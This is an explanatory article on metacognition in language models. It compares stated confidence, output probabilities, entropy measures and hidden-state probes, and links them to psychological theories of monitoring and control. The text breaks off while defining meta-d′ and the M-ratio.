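# Metacognition in language models: reading reliability from internal geometry or from stated confidence

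## Three ways to estimate whether a model's answer is right

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It gets some factual questions wrong, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so anyone who relies on it needs other evidence about which answers to trust. There are three ways to get that evidence. A user can ask the model how sure it is. An observer can examine its output, using either the probabilities behind an answer or how much repeated answers agree. An observer with access to the model's internals can also estimate the chance of an error from the numbers the model computes while producing the answer. Much of this research is called metacognition, the psychologists' word for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking.

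In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download), "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, so the right answer is Volvo Buses, or simply Volvo. The model's most likely answer by far was "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58. The researchers then scored six candidate answers in several ways, three of which appear here.

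| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | P(True) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. A user can ask for a figure from 0 to 100, for example, and the model writes it as ordinary text. The table has no column for this method. Gekhman and colleagues tried it with several scales, found that it performed poorly on their questions, and left it out of the main study. They note that stated scores have mainly worked on reasoning tasks, whereas their questions ask for obscure facts such as an author or a record label.

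### Evidence in the output

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it either picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities or always takes the most likely one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model writes exactly that answer. This chance is 0.761 for "BMW" and so small for "Volvo Buses" that the answer never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

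Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. With natural logarithms, H is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. High entropy can reflect uncertainty about only the wording of an answer. For example, if a model splits its probability between "Volvo" and "The maker is Volvo", entropy is high at the first token even though both answers name the same maker.

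Semantic entropy avoids that problem. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to compute it. The researcher samples several answers to one question, uses a second model to group the answers that mean the same thing (two answers share a group if each implies the other), and computes the entropy over the groups instead of the tokens. Five answers of "Volvo" and five of "The maker is Volvo" form one group, so the semantic entropy is 0. Five of "Volvo" and five of "BMW" form two groups, so it is 0.69. This method requires several generations per question, while token entropy requires only one.

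P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". This resembles asking the model for its confidence, except that the researcher takes the number from the next-word probabilities instead of having the model write it. P(True) is therefore an output-based measure, like the entropies. In the Volvo case, P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" a high score that you wouldn't have predicted from its generation probability, but it gives "BMW Group" exactly the same score.

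A mistake the model is confident in is hard to catch with any of these methods. The model puts high probability on the wrong answer, repeats it when sampled again, and may well endorse it when shown it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that output-based measures did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, on questions that invite popular misconceptions. On ordinary question sets, P(True) did about as well as a score from the model's internals, so the weakness is limited to a particular kind of question.

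### Evidence in the hidden states

A language model turns input text into output probabilities through a series of processing stages, called layers. Qwen2-7B has 28. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token so far, called the token's hidden state at that layer. This list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and several thousand in current open models.

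A list of 768 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 768 axes. Distance and angle work in this space as they do on paper, which is why people speak of a model's internal geometry. A direction is an arrow in the space along which some property changes. For example, a researcher can average the hidden states of many correct answers, do the same for many wrong ones, and draw an arrow from the wrong average to the correct average. If correctness has a simple geometric form inside the model, new correct answers should tend to lie further along the arrow than new wrong ones.

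Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows u and v point the same way, regardless of their lengths: cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. Cho and colleagues report that the correctness directions they obtained from two different question sets were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08 (ignoring sign).

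A probe is a small statistical model that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the answer. The most common kind is logistic regression, p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights form a direction, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 questions. For each question, they took one correct answer the model had generated and one wrong answer they had sampled from it. They fed each answer back in with the question, recorded the hidden states, and fitted the weights to tell the two apart. They did this for every layer and kept the layer whose probe worked best on a separate development set.

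On the Volvo question, the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. That puts all eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in the right order, compared with five for P(True) and three for the plain probability of the answer. This example was chosen for illustration and comes from a favourable model. Over some 1,700 questions, the probe beat the best output-based score for all three models in the study, but the average relative gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

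Probes can also predict a quantity instead of a yes or no. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted a model only for answers, without mentioning confidence. It then fitted a ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises large weights) to predict how often the model gets each question right across repeated samples. Positions along a single direction correlated with that frequency at r = 0.80. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. This improved accuracy most on questions where the model's repeated answers showed no preference for the correct one.

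A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict the property, but not where that information came from. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict, before the model began answering, whether its sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually worked from the first or second layer. But a crude classifier that used only the words of the question did as well or better in nine of eleven such tests. The early-layer probes may have only detected that some kinds of question are harder than others, which can be judged from the questions alone.

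### Why a reading from inside is still external

An external signal is any measure that an observer takes, wherever the observer takes it from. A probe score is external even though it comes from the model's hidden states, because the observer chose the layer, supplied the labels, fitted the weights and took the reading. The model was not given the score and answered "BMW" regardless. P(True) and both entropies are also external. Stated confidence is the only measure that the model itself reports.

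Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field. They discuss a system in which a probe improves a model's decisions about when to use a tool, and they attribute the gain to an external intervention rather than the model's judgement. Usage varies between papers, though. Gekhman and colleagues call token probabilities "external" and hidden states "internal", because they ask whether information shows up in the output. Readers therefore have to check whether these words describe where the number comes from or who or what measures it.

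Even a model's stated confidence can rest on knowledge that an outside observer could have. In the experiments in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models trained to predict their own accuracy did so partly by learning which topics they did well or badly on. Anyone with the same training questions and results could have learned this too, so the paper calls it "third-person metacognition".

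### Calibration and discrimination

The two common standards for comparing these measures are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard definition. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

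ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. An ECE of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins. When Ghosh and colleagues scored the same probe on the same 842 answers with 10 bins instead of 15, its ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination. The curve shows how many right and wrong answers are accepted as the score threshold falls. Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In their example of GPT-3.5 answering multiple-choice questions,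 the AUROC is 0.778, and the model is also overconfident.

In a hypothetical example of how far the two can differ, a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right answer with a wrong one.

| Scores for the ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for each right answer, 0.1 for each wrong one | 0.46 | 1.0 |

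If every answer gets a score of 60%, all ten fall in one bin with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60. Calibration is perfect because the gap is zero, but all 24 pairs are ties, so the scores can't be used to find the four mistakes. Raising every score to 90% widens the gap to 0.30 and leaves the ties unchanged. In the last row, the right answers fall in a bin with confidence 0.3 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.7, and the wrong answers fall in a bin with confidence 0.1 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.1. Weighting the gaps by each bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, the worst in the table, even though these scores separate every wrong answer from the right ones.

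"A more reliable measure" can mean one with better calibration or one with better discrimination. Someone who wants to act on the number itself, for instance to decide whether an 80% chance is good enough, needs calibration. Someone who wants to send the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers to a human checker needs discrimination, and for that purpose scores of 0.3 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones work as well as 0.99 and 0.01. Poor calibration is also much easier to fix. Given some labelled examples, one can learn to map 0.3 to 1 and 0.1 to 0, but no remapping helps a measure that gives every answer the same score. The Volvo probe was also somewhat miscalibrated, since its score for "Volvo Buses" was the highest of the six but still under one half.

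The same pattern appears in real data. On those 842 answers, of which about 28% were right, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence (after calibration) with agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. They also computed resolution, which measures how far accuracy in the separate bins spreads out around the overall accuracy and is zero for a measure that never varies, like the constant 60%. Agreement had a resolution of 0.064, twice the 0.032 for stated confidence. The stated figures looked well calibrated largely because they stayed close to the overall success rate. All five models came from one family and had at most 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that define a model), so the exact ratio may not hold for other models.

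When Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples before a P(True) question, calibration improved, but the scores became only slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A paper that reports only one of these measures therefore gives an incomplete comparison.

### Scoring answers the model did not write

For any result about hidden states, it is also worth checking who wrote the answers that the researchers scored. In many studies the model writes nothing. Instead, the researchers run a question and a supplied answer through the model and record the hidden states. This is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where a model predicts each next token of an existing text. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that when the model predicts wrongly, the trainer puts in the correct token and has the model continue from there.

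The method has advantages for probing. Cho and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising hard topics. The labels come with the data, so nobody has to judge free-form text. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across eleven models. These figures measure how well correctness can be read from the hidden states when the model processes a given answer. Cho and colleagues leave open how well the same probes would flag errors in answers the models write themselves, partly because results on free-form answers depend a good deal on who or what grades them.

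Supplying an answer can also itself change the model's hidden state. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) ran each question three times, with a correct one-token answer, with a plausible wrong one, and with none. This matching removes differences in length and sentence structure. But a shift in the hidden state after a wrong token could mean that the model is rejecting a false fact, or only that it is adjusting to a word it would not have chosen. The researchers needed another run with random tokens to distinguish between these explanations.

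Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model in their set-up had no way to tell tokens it had written from tokens someone else had given it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models with post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) treat the two differently. The models' token entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. In one control, they had the same model read conversations in the same format and varied only whether the assistant's turns were its own or another model's. The hidden states that tracked surprise and entropy lay at nearly right angles in the two cases.

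That experiment measured entropy, not correctness, so it does not prove that a probe trained on supplied answers will fail on a model's own answers, but it is a reason to test for this. The entropy difference also varied with model size, from almost none at about 2 billion parameters to its largest at about 70 billion. Most probing studies use models at the lower end of that range, so their results may understate the problem in larger models.

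Gekhman and colleagues sampled candidate answers from the model and added the correct answer by hand when 1,000 samples had failed to produce it, which happened on 64% of the questions. The Volvo table includes both kinds of answer. The model generated "BMW" itself, and the probe's low score of 0.024 was a sound warning about it. The researchers added "Volvo Buses", so its score of 0.465 applies to an answer that a user of the model would almost certainly never have seen.

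## What Flavell and Nelson and Narens mean by metacognition

Most papers on metacognition in language models trace the idea to two accounts of human thinking, one published by the developmental psychologist John Flavell in 1979 and the other by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens in 1990. Many of these papers then use the word in their own way, and Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition in the work they surveyed. Some researchers apply it to any model that reflects on its output and revises it, while others mean a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations. The older accounts are more exact, and they bear on when information about an error counts as the model's own knowledge, which can't be determined from accuracy scores.

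### Flavell's four components

Flavell divided metacognition into knowledge, experiences, goals and strategies. A student revising for a geography exam can illustrate all four.

Metacognitive knowledge is what a person believes about thinking, including their own, and it covers people, tasks and strategies. The student may believe that she is worse at names than at maps, that recalling a capital is harder than picking it from a list, and that testing herself works better than rereading. She holds these beliefs even when she is not working on a question.

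Metacognitive experiences are what a student feels or notices while she works, such as a sense that a chapter is beyond her. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) translate Flavell's account and Nelson and Narens's account into algorithms for language models. Oh and Gobet separate experiences of difficulty, which come before the student tries a strategy, from evaluative experiences about how the attempt went.

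Her goal is to pass the exam, and her strategies are what she does to achieve it. Rereading a chapter to learn it is what Flavell called a cognitive strategy, while testing herself to find out whether she has learned it is a metacognitive one.

The components of Flavell's model affect one another in a cycle. A person's goal brings relevant knowledge to mind, a feeling of difficulty guides their choice of strategy, and the result produces a new feeling, which may prompt a check or change what they believe about themselves. Oh and Gobet wrote this out as a loop and found gaps. Flavell included no way to store information between rounds, so the model cannot end the loop after, say, five failed attempts. He also did not explain how a failed strategy changes a person's beliefs. Oh and Gobet's own version is purely theoretical, and they did not test it on a language model.

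### Nelson and Narens: two levels

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into an object level, which carries out a mental task, and a meta level, which monitors and controls it. When the student tries to recall the capital of Australia, her search through memory belongs to the object level, while her sense that she is making progress and her decision to keep searching belong to the meta level.

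Information flows between the levels in both directions. Monitoring carries information about the state of the object level up to the meta level. Control runs downward and starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Control by itself brings back no information, so a system that only issues instructions cannot detect whether they worked.

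The meta level also contains a model of the object level, a changing internal picture of how the work is going. Nelson and Narens cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 demonstration that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process towards a goal. The object level has no model of the meta level, and this asymmetry makes one level "meta" to the other. Two department heads can exchange information about their departments without either being the other's meta level.

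Nelson and Narens distinguish four judgements that people make about their own memory:

| Judgement | When a person makes it | What it predicts or assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | before studying | how hard an item will be to learn |
| Judgement of learning | during or after study, about an item they can recall now | whether they will recall it in a later test |
| Feeling of knowing | during or after study, about an item they cannot recall now | whether they know it anyway and will remember it later |
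| Confidence | after giving an answer | whether that answer is right |

The first three do not correlate highly with one another, so they probably draw on somewhat different aspects of memory. This is a reason for caution with language models, because a result about confidence in a finished answer may not hold for a prediction made before answering.

Control relies on these judgements even when they are wrong. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, people were told to study each item for as long as they needed to be sure of recalling it. They later recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens propose that people decide when to stop studying by comparing their judgement of learning with the level of mastery they are aiming for. If so, people who overestimate their learning stop too early.

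### Self-report as a measuring instrument

Nelson and Narens knew that psychologists had good reasons to distrust introspection, so they proposed treating people as "imperfect measuring devices" of their own internal processes. They wanted psychologists to study self-reports the way an optics researcher studies a telescope, to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts. An early astronomer, by contrast, might have assumed that the telescope gives a true picture of the sky. Under their approach, psychologists treat a report of 70% confidence as data for a theory to explain, and they measure how accurate it is.

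In 1976, Nelson and Narens showed people pairs of numbers and words once each, then asked which pairs they were more likely to recognise later. The answers were highly consistent with each other and when the question was repeated, but they barely predicted which pairs people later recognised. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, which gives the same wrong image every time. They eventually concluded that a single viewing had not fixed the pairs in long-term memory well enough for people to monitor them. Similarly, a language model may give the same confidence figure each time a user repeats a question, even if that figure doesn't predict whether its answer is correct.

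A spoken report can also differ from the confidence behind it. Suppose someone thinks of two plausible answers, feels confident about each, and is allowed to give only one. They may report low confidence because they know the other could be right. This could explain why, in another result Nelson and Narens describe, people who had given a wrong answer later recalled the right one 29% of the time without further study, compared with 5% for people who had given no answer.

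Nelson and Narens preferred to score such judgements with a measure called gamma, G = (C − D) / (C + D). C is the number of pairs that the judgements put in the right order, D is the number they put in the wrong order, and ties are not counted. Like AUROC, gamma measures discrimination. The Volvo example has eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. P(True) ordered five of them correctly and two incorrectly, and tied on one. Its gamma is (5 − 2) / 7 = 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance, and its AUROC is 5.5 / 8 = 0.69.

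### Reading the memory or inferring from cues

Psychologists have disagreed about where these judgements come from. The direct-access view is that people read the strength of a memory trace, the lasting record that learning leaves behind. Koriat and Maayan (2005) date this view to work of the 1960s, including Hart's studies of the feeling of knowing. The rival view is that people infer from cues how likely they are to remember, without access to the trace's strength.

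Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed that the feeling of knowing is a by-product of searching memory. On this account, fragments come to mind during the search, such as a first letter or a related fact, and the feeling depends on how much comes and how easily. A search that goes wrong can therefore make the judgement wrong too. Koriat contrasts this with the direct-access view, which he explains using a computer's file directory, where a user can check that a file exists without opening it. If memory had something similar, a person could correctly sense that they know a name even while the search for it fails or turns up a wrong one.

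In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) sorts the cues for judgements of learning into three classes. Intrinsic cues belong to the material, such as how closely two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues belong to the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. Mnemonic cues arise from the person's own processing, and the best known is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. In four experiments with word pairs, item difficulty had about the same effect on judgements as on recall, but repetition and viewing time had less effect on judgements than on recall. Practice made people underconfident, which worsened calibration, but it helped them tell which items they would remember. Koriat attributed this improvement to a shift from intrinsic to mnemonic cues.

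The best evidence against direct access comes from cases where a cue misleads. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat and Helstrup, 2007) describes an experiment in which Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz asked people questions and then asked how likely they were to recall each answer later. People gave higher estimates for answers that had come to them quickly, but they recalled those answers less often. In another experiment, Koriat and colleagues told people to expect a test immediately, after a day or after a week. Recall fell steeply with the delay, but people's predictions did not change. Yet when the researchers asked other people how many words a learner would remember after each delay, their estimates closely matched the real decline. People evidently knew about forgetting but did not use that knowledge when they judged individual words.

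A supporter of direct access can explain a weak correlation between judgement and recall, because recall also depends on things other than trace strength. Judgements that are higher for items people recall less well are much harder to explain. Later work such as *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* assumes that monitoring judgements are inferences from cues. These cues are usually helpful, though, and Koriat and Helstrup stress that such misleading judgements are exceptions and that people's predictions are generally moderately accurate.

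In this tradition, an inference from cues still counts as metacognition, so a language model's confidence could count even if it rests on cues. Koriat notes that one person's judgements of learning moderately predict what another person will remember, probably because the same items are hard for both. The difficulty of a question is likewise a cue available to both a language model and an observer. The model would have an advantage over the observer only if it used cues from its own processing, the counterpart of fluency in people.

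### Where the fit to language models is loose

Each element of the two accounts has a rough counterpart in a language model:

| Element | Closest counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive knowledge | learned tendencies to be more confident on some topics than others | may come from text about what people find hard, not from the model's own record |
| Metacognitive experience | a hidden state that varies with uncertainty about the current answer | Flavell meant something a person feels, and measuring a hidden state cannot establish a feeling |
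| Goal | the instruction in the prompt | someone else sets it, and training may have favoured other aims |
| Strategy | checking a calculation or searching for a source | the model may write out a check from habit, without any sign of doubt |
| Object level | the computation that produces the answer | the same layers also produce the confidence report |
| Meta level | any computation that receives information about the answer and can change what follows | nobody has found a clear boundary around it |
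| Model of the object level | a running estimate of whether the answer is going well | a researcher may be able to compute such an estimate that the network itself never uses |
| Monitoring | information passing from the answer to that estimate | a confidence report may instead rest on the wording of the question |
| Control | changing, withholding or checking the answer | a fixed habit of caution can look the same |

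The meta level is the hardest part to apply to language models. Koriat and Helstrup warn that even in people the levels are not sharply separated, since one process can serve either level at different times. In a language model, one network writes the answer and then the confidence figure, token by token. While writing the figure, it can draw on hidden states from the answer, which makes monitoring possible. It can also just judge how plausible the answer's text looks, as any reader could.

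Some of the four judgements apply to language models more easily than others. A confidence figure that a model gives after answering is much like a person's confidence in a recalled answer, and a prediction made before answering resembles a feeling of knowing. Judgements of learning are harder to place, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it has no obvious equivalent of remembering something next week. Liu and colleagues report that GPT models largely failed to predict their own later memory performance, but it is unclear whether newer models would fail too.

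### A model that states 70%

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) separates two standards that papers often conflate. In the strict sense, metacognition means that a system's reported confidence matches its internal credence (its own degree of belief), whether or not the answer is correct. In the behavioural sense, it means that reported confidence matches correctness. Liu and colleagues call the strict match faithful calibration, to distinguish it from ordinary calibration.

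Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. Its reports meet the behavioural standard for calibration. But suppose it also gives the same answer to each question in 95 of 100 repeated attempts. If that repetition rate is the model's credence, it should have reported 95%, so its reports fail the strict test. Another model might repeat each answer 70% of the time and state 70%, but get only 40 of the 100 questions right. That model reports its credence faithfully, but its credence is too high.

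Oliveira measured only the behavioural kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, gave 100% confidence on eleven of twelve factual questions and 95% on the other. Automatic marking scored eight of the twelve answers as correct, but it rejected at least one right answer because of a middle initial. The confidence reports are poor by the behavioural standard because they hardly vary between right and wrong answers. They could still be faithful if the model's internal credence was also close to 100% every time, but the experiment could not check this. The result illustrates how reports can fail one standard and still meet the other, but twelve questions are too few to tell us much about the model in general.

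The strict standard is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide which number inside the model is its credence. Oliveira allows several, including token probabilities, hidden activations and variation across repeated answers, and these can disagree badly. In the Volvo example, a model that stated 76% for "BMW" would have been faithful to its generation probability but far from the probe's score.

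In Flavell's terms, the stated 70% could express metacognitive knowledge, such as the model's general belief about how well it does on geography, or something closer to an experience of working on this particular question. Nelson and Narens would treat the figure as the output of an instrument whose accuracy nobody has yet measured. On either account, the number alone is not enough to infer monitoring.

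### A model that declines without a reason

Declining to answer is an act of control. In Nelson and Narens's account, a person who searches memory and finds nothing keeps searching only while the feeling of knowing is strong enough and the answer seems worth the effort. People search longer when the feeling of knowing is stronger, which suggests that monitoring guides the decision to give up.

A single refusal doesn't show whether a language model registered that it was likely to be wrong or declines every question of that type. An observer can tell only by comparing many refusals with what the model would have got right. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) made a similar comparison with 20 models. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. The main score was the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn, which is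 zero for a model that withdraws both at the same rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a difference of 39.4 percentage points, so its withdrawals were informative about its errors. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even though it got every answer right on four of the five tasks concerned. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept at least 95% of their answers, or nearly that many, whether the answers were right or wrong. Cacioli describes this last pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring, since both would leave the choices unrelated to correctness. The figures come from a single run per model, so some of the differences may be noise.

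A model can show selective control after answering a question but very little before, as Sonnet did. In a separate task, Sonnet had to choose before attempting the question whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline, and it answered directly 98.6% of the time.

For Flavell, declining to answer is a strategy, and it would be part of a metacognitive cycle if a sense of difficulty or knowledge of a weakness had led to it. When a model refuses without explanation, we can't tell whether either did. The strict and behavioural standards for confidence reports also don't apply directly, because the model has reported no confidence. Cacioli's difference score extends the behavioural idea from reports to choices.

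### A probe that detects an error the model never acts on

In the Volvo example, a probe gave "BMW" a score of 0.024, and the model answered "BMW" anyway. This closely resembles one of the arrangements Nelson and Narens drew in their 1990 paper to contrast with their two-level system, a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but no control over it. Their example is a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history.

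When a researcher probes a model's hidden states, information flows from the model to an observer. This is monitoring, but the meta level consists of the researcher and the probe. It doesn't establish that the model monitors itself, because hidden states can differ between right and wrong answers without any later computation in the model using the difference. The model could also register a likely error and do nothing about it, since Nelson and Narens treat monitoring and control as logically independent, so a failure to act doesn't rule out self-monitoring. Determining whether the model monitors itself requires experiments that test whether it uses the signal.

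Flavell's account more clearly excludes the case where an observer reads reliability from a model's internal geometry. The observer has no evidence of a metacognitive experience, and the model neither adopts a strategy in response nor changes its beliefs about its own abilities. Flavell's cycle can run without deliberate thought, so a lack of awareness would not rule it out, but the information would still have to influence how the model approaches the task. Koriat and Helstrup note that psychologists still dispute whether monitoring and control that happen outside conscious control count as metacognition.

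Koriat's 1993 paper warns that a study may define errors from the experimenter's view rather than the participant's. He imagines an experimenter asking for the name of the principality between France and Spain. If the participant answers "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If the participant answers "Liechtenstein", the experimenter treats it as a failure of recall and asks whether the participant feels they know the answer. But the participant may be equally sure in both cases, and only the experimenter knows that one answer is wrong. A probe's labels also depend on outside knowledge of which answers are wrong.

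The behavioural standard compares the model's reports with the truth and doesn't use the probe. The strict standard can be applied only if the probe's score counts as the model's credence. If it does, a model that reports 90% confidence in "BMW" when the probe's score is about 2% has misreported its credence. If the score reflects only what a researcher can extract using labels, the same 90% may be an honest report of a mistaken belief.

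## What a model's stated confidence tracks

Anyone who can message a model can ask how sure it is, so stated confidence is available even for closed models whose token probabilities and hidden states outsiders cannot see. It is less clear what the reply depends on, but researchers have found signs that it follows the chance that the answer is right, the model's habits with numbers, and its readiness to stand by what it has written.

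### How researchers ask for a rating

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for an answer and a percentage in a single prompt. The scale need not run from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied the two limits and asked for a whole number between them, explaining that the lower limit meant no confidence and the upper one absolute certainty.

Other researchers ask a model to express its confidence in words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question, then put its answer into a new prompt and asked it to choose from a set of phrases such as "Almost certain". Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities, and the researchers used the middle of the range as the model's confidence rating.

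A rating can also come before the answer. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a rating between 0 and 1 before it started a problem and another after it finished. They forbade any calculation or partial answer before the first rating, so the model had little besides the question to base it on. They call the first rating a feeling of knowing and the second a judgement of learning, but in Nelson and Narens's scheme the second is confidence in a finished answer.

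The wording of a confidence request can also reduce a model's accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small models the same trivia questions with two prompts. Five of the models got between 59% and 76% right when asked for an answer and a confidence percentage, but only 0.2% to 4.2% when asked for one of ten confidence phrases and no reasoning. The drop may have occurred because the second prompt told the models to rate "the answer above" without first telling them to answer the question. The phrases alone are unlikely to be the cause, since Kumaran and colleagues used them without trouble when the answer was already in the prompt.

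### Round numbers and ratings near the maximum

Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight models on TruthfulQA, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). On the usual 0–100 confidence scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68.4% of its answers 100, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

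This clustering seems to be more than harmless rounding of a good estimate, because the models adapted poorly when Dai and Wang changed the scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of every model's ratings were multiples of five, though only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range are. Qwen3-30B also put 21.2% of its ratings well outside the permitted range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' ratings crowded closer to the top and became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

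A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best separation for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that Dai and Wang added for this comparison. The gains over a 0–100 scale were modest. The coarser scales may have done worse partly because the scoring counted a rating as high only if it was more than 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10, only the top value meets that threshold.

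Even ratings this coarse can rank answers fairly well. On the 0–100 scale, the AUROC averaged over the three question sets ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

Small models can do much worse. Cacioli's saturation study tested seven models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines. On average, 91.7% of a model's confidence ratings on 524 trivia questions were 95 or higher. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B never gave a rating below 50.

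Cacioli borrowed a check from clinical psychology, where researchers screen questionnaires for people who give the same response to everything. A model fails if more than 95% of its confidence ratings fall on the same side of 50, or if it gives high ratings to at least 95% of its wrong answers (with a margin for sampling error). All seven models failed, although their AUROCs were still slightly above chance, between 0.527 and 0.683. Those figures depended on the few answers that the models rated below the ceiling.

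These results come from one short prompt and from models that always wrote their most likely next token. They do not show that the models lacked information about their errors. Cacioli averaged each question's ratings across the models, and these averages had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty.

### Knowing answers and knowing which answers are right

A high AUROC can partly reflect how easy a task is. Someone who sees a signal clearly makes few mistakes, and these tend to come on the faintest trials, where anyone would feel unsure. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people do a task from how well they judge their own performance.

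Suppose someone looks at faint patterns and says whether each one tilts left or right. A hit is a "left" response to a left-tilting pattern, and a false alarm is a "left" response to a right-tilting one. The person's sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give about 1 − (−1) = 2.

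The person also rates their confidence in each response. An ideal observer, who bases the response and the rating on the same evidence, would show a predictable relation between confidence and accuracy for any given d′. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that this ideal observer would need in order to match the relation in the person's actual ratings. The M-ratio divides one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

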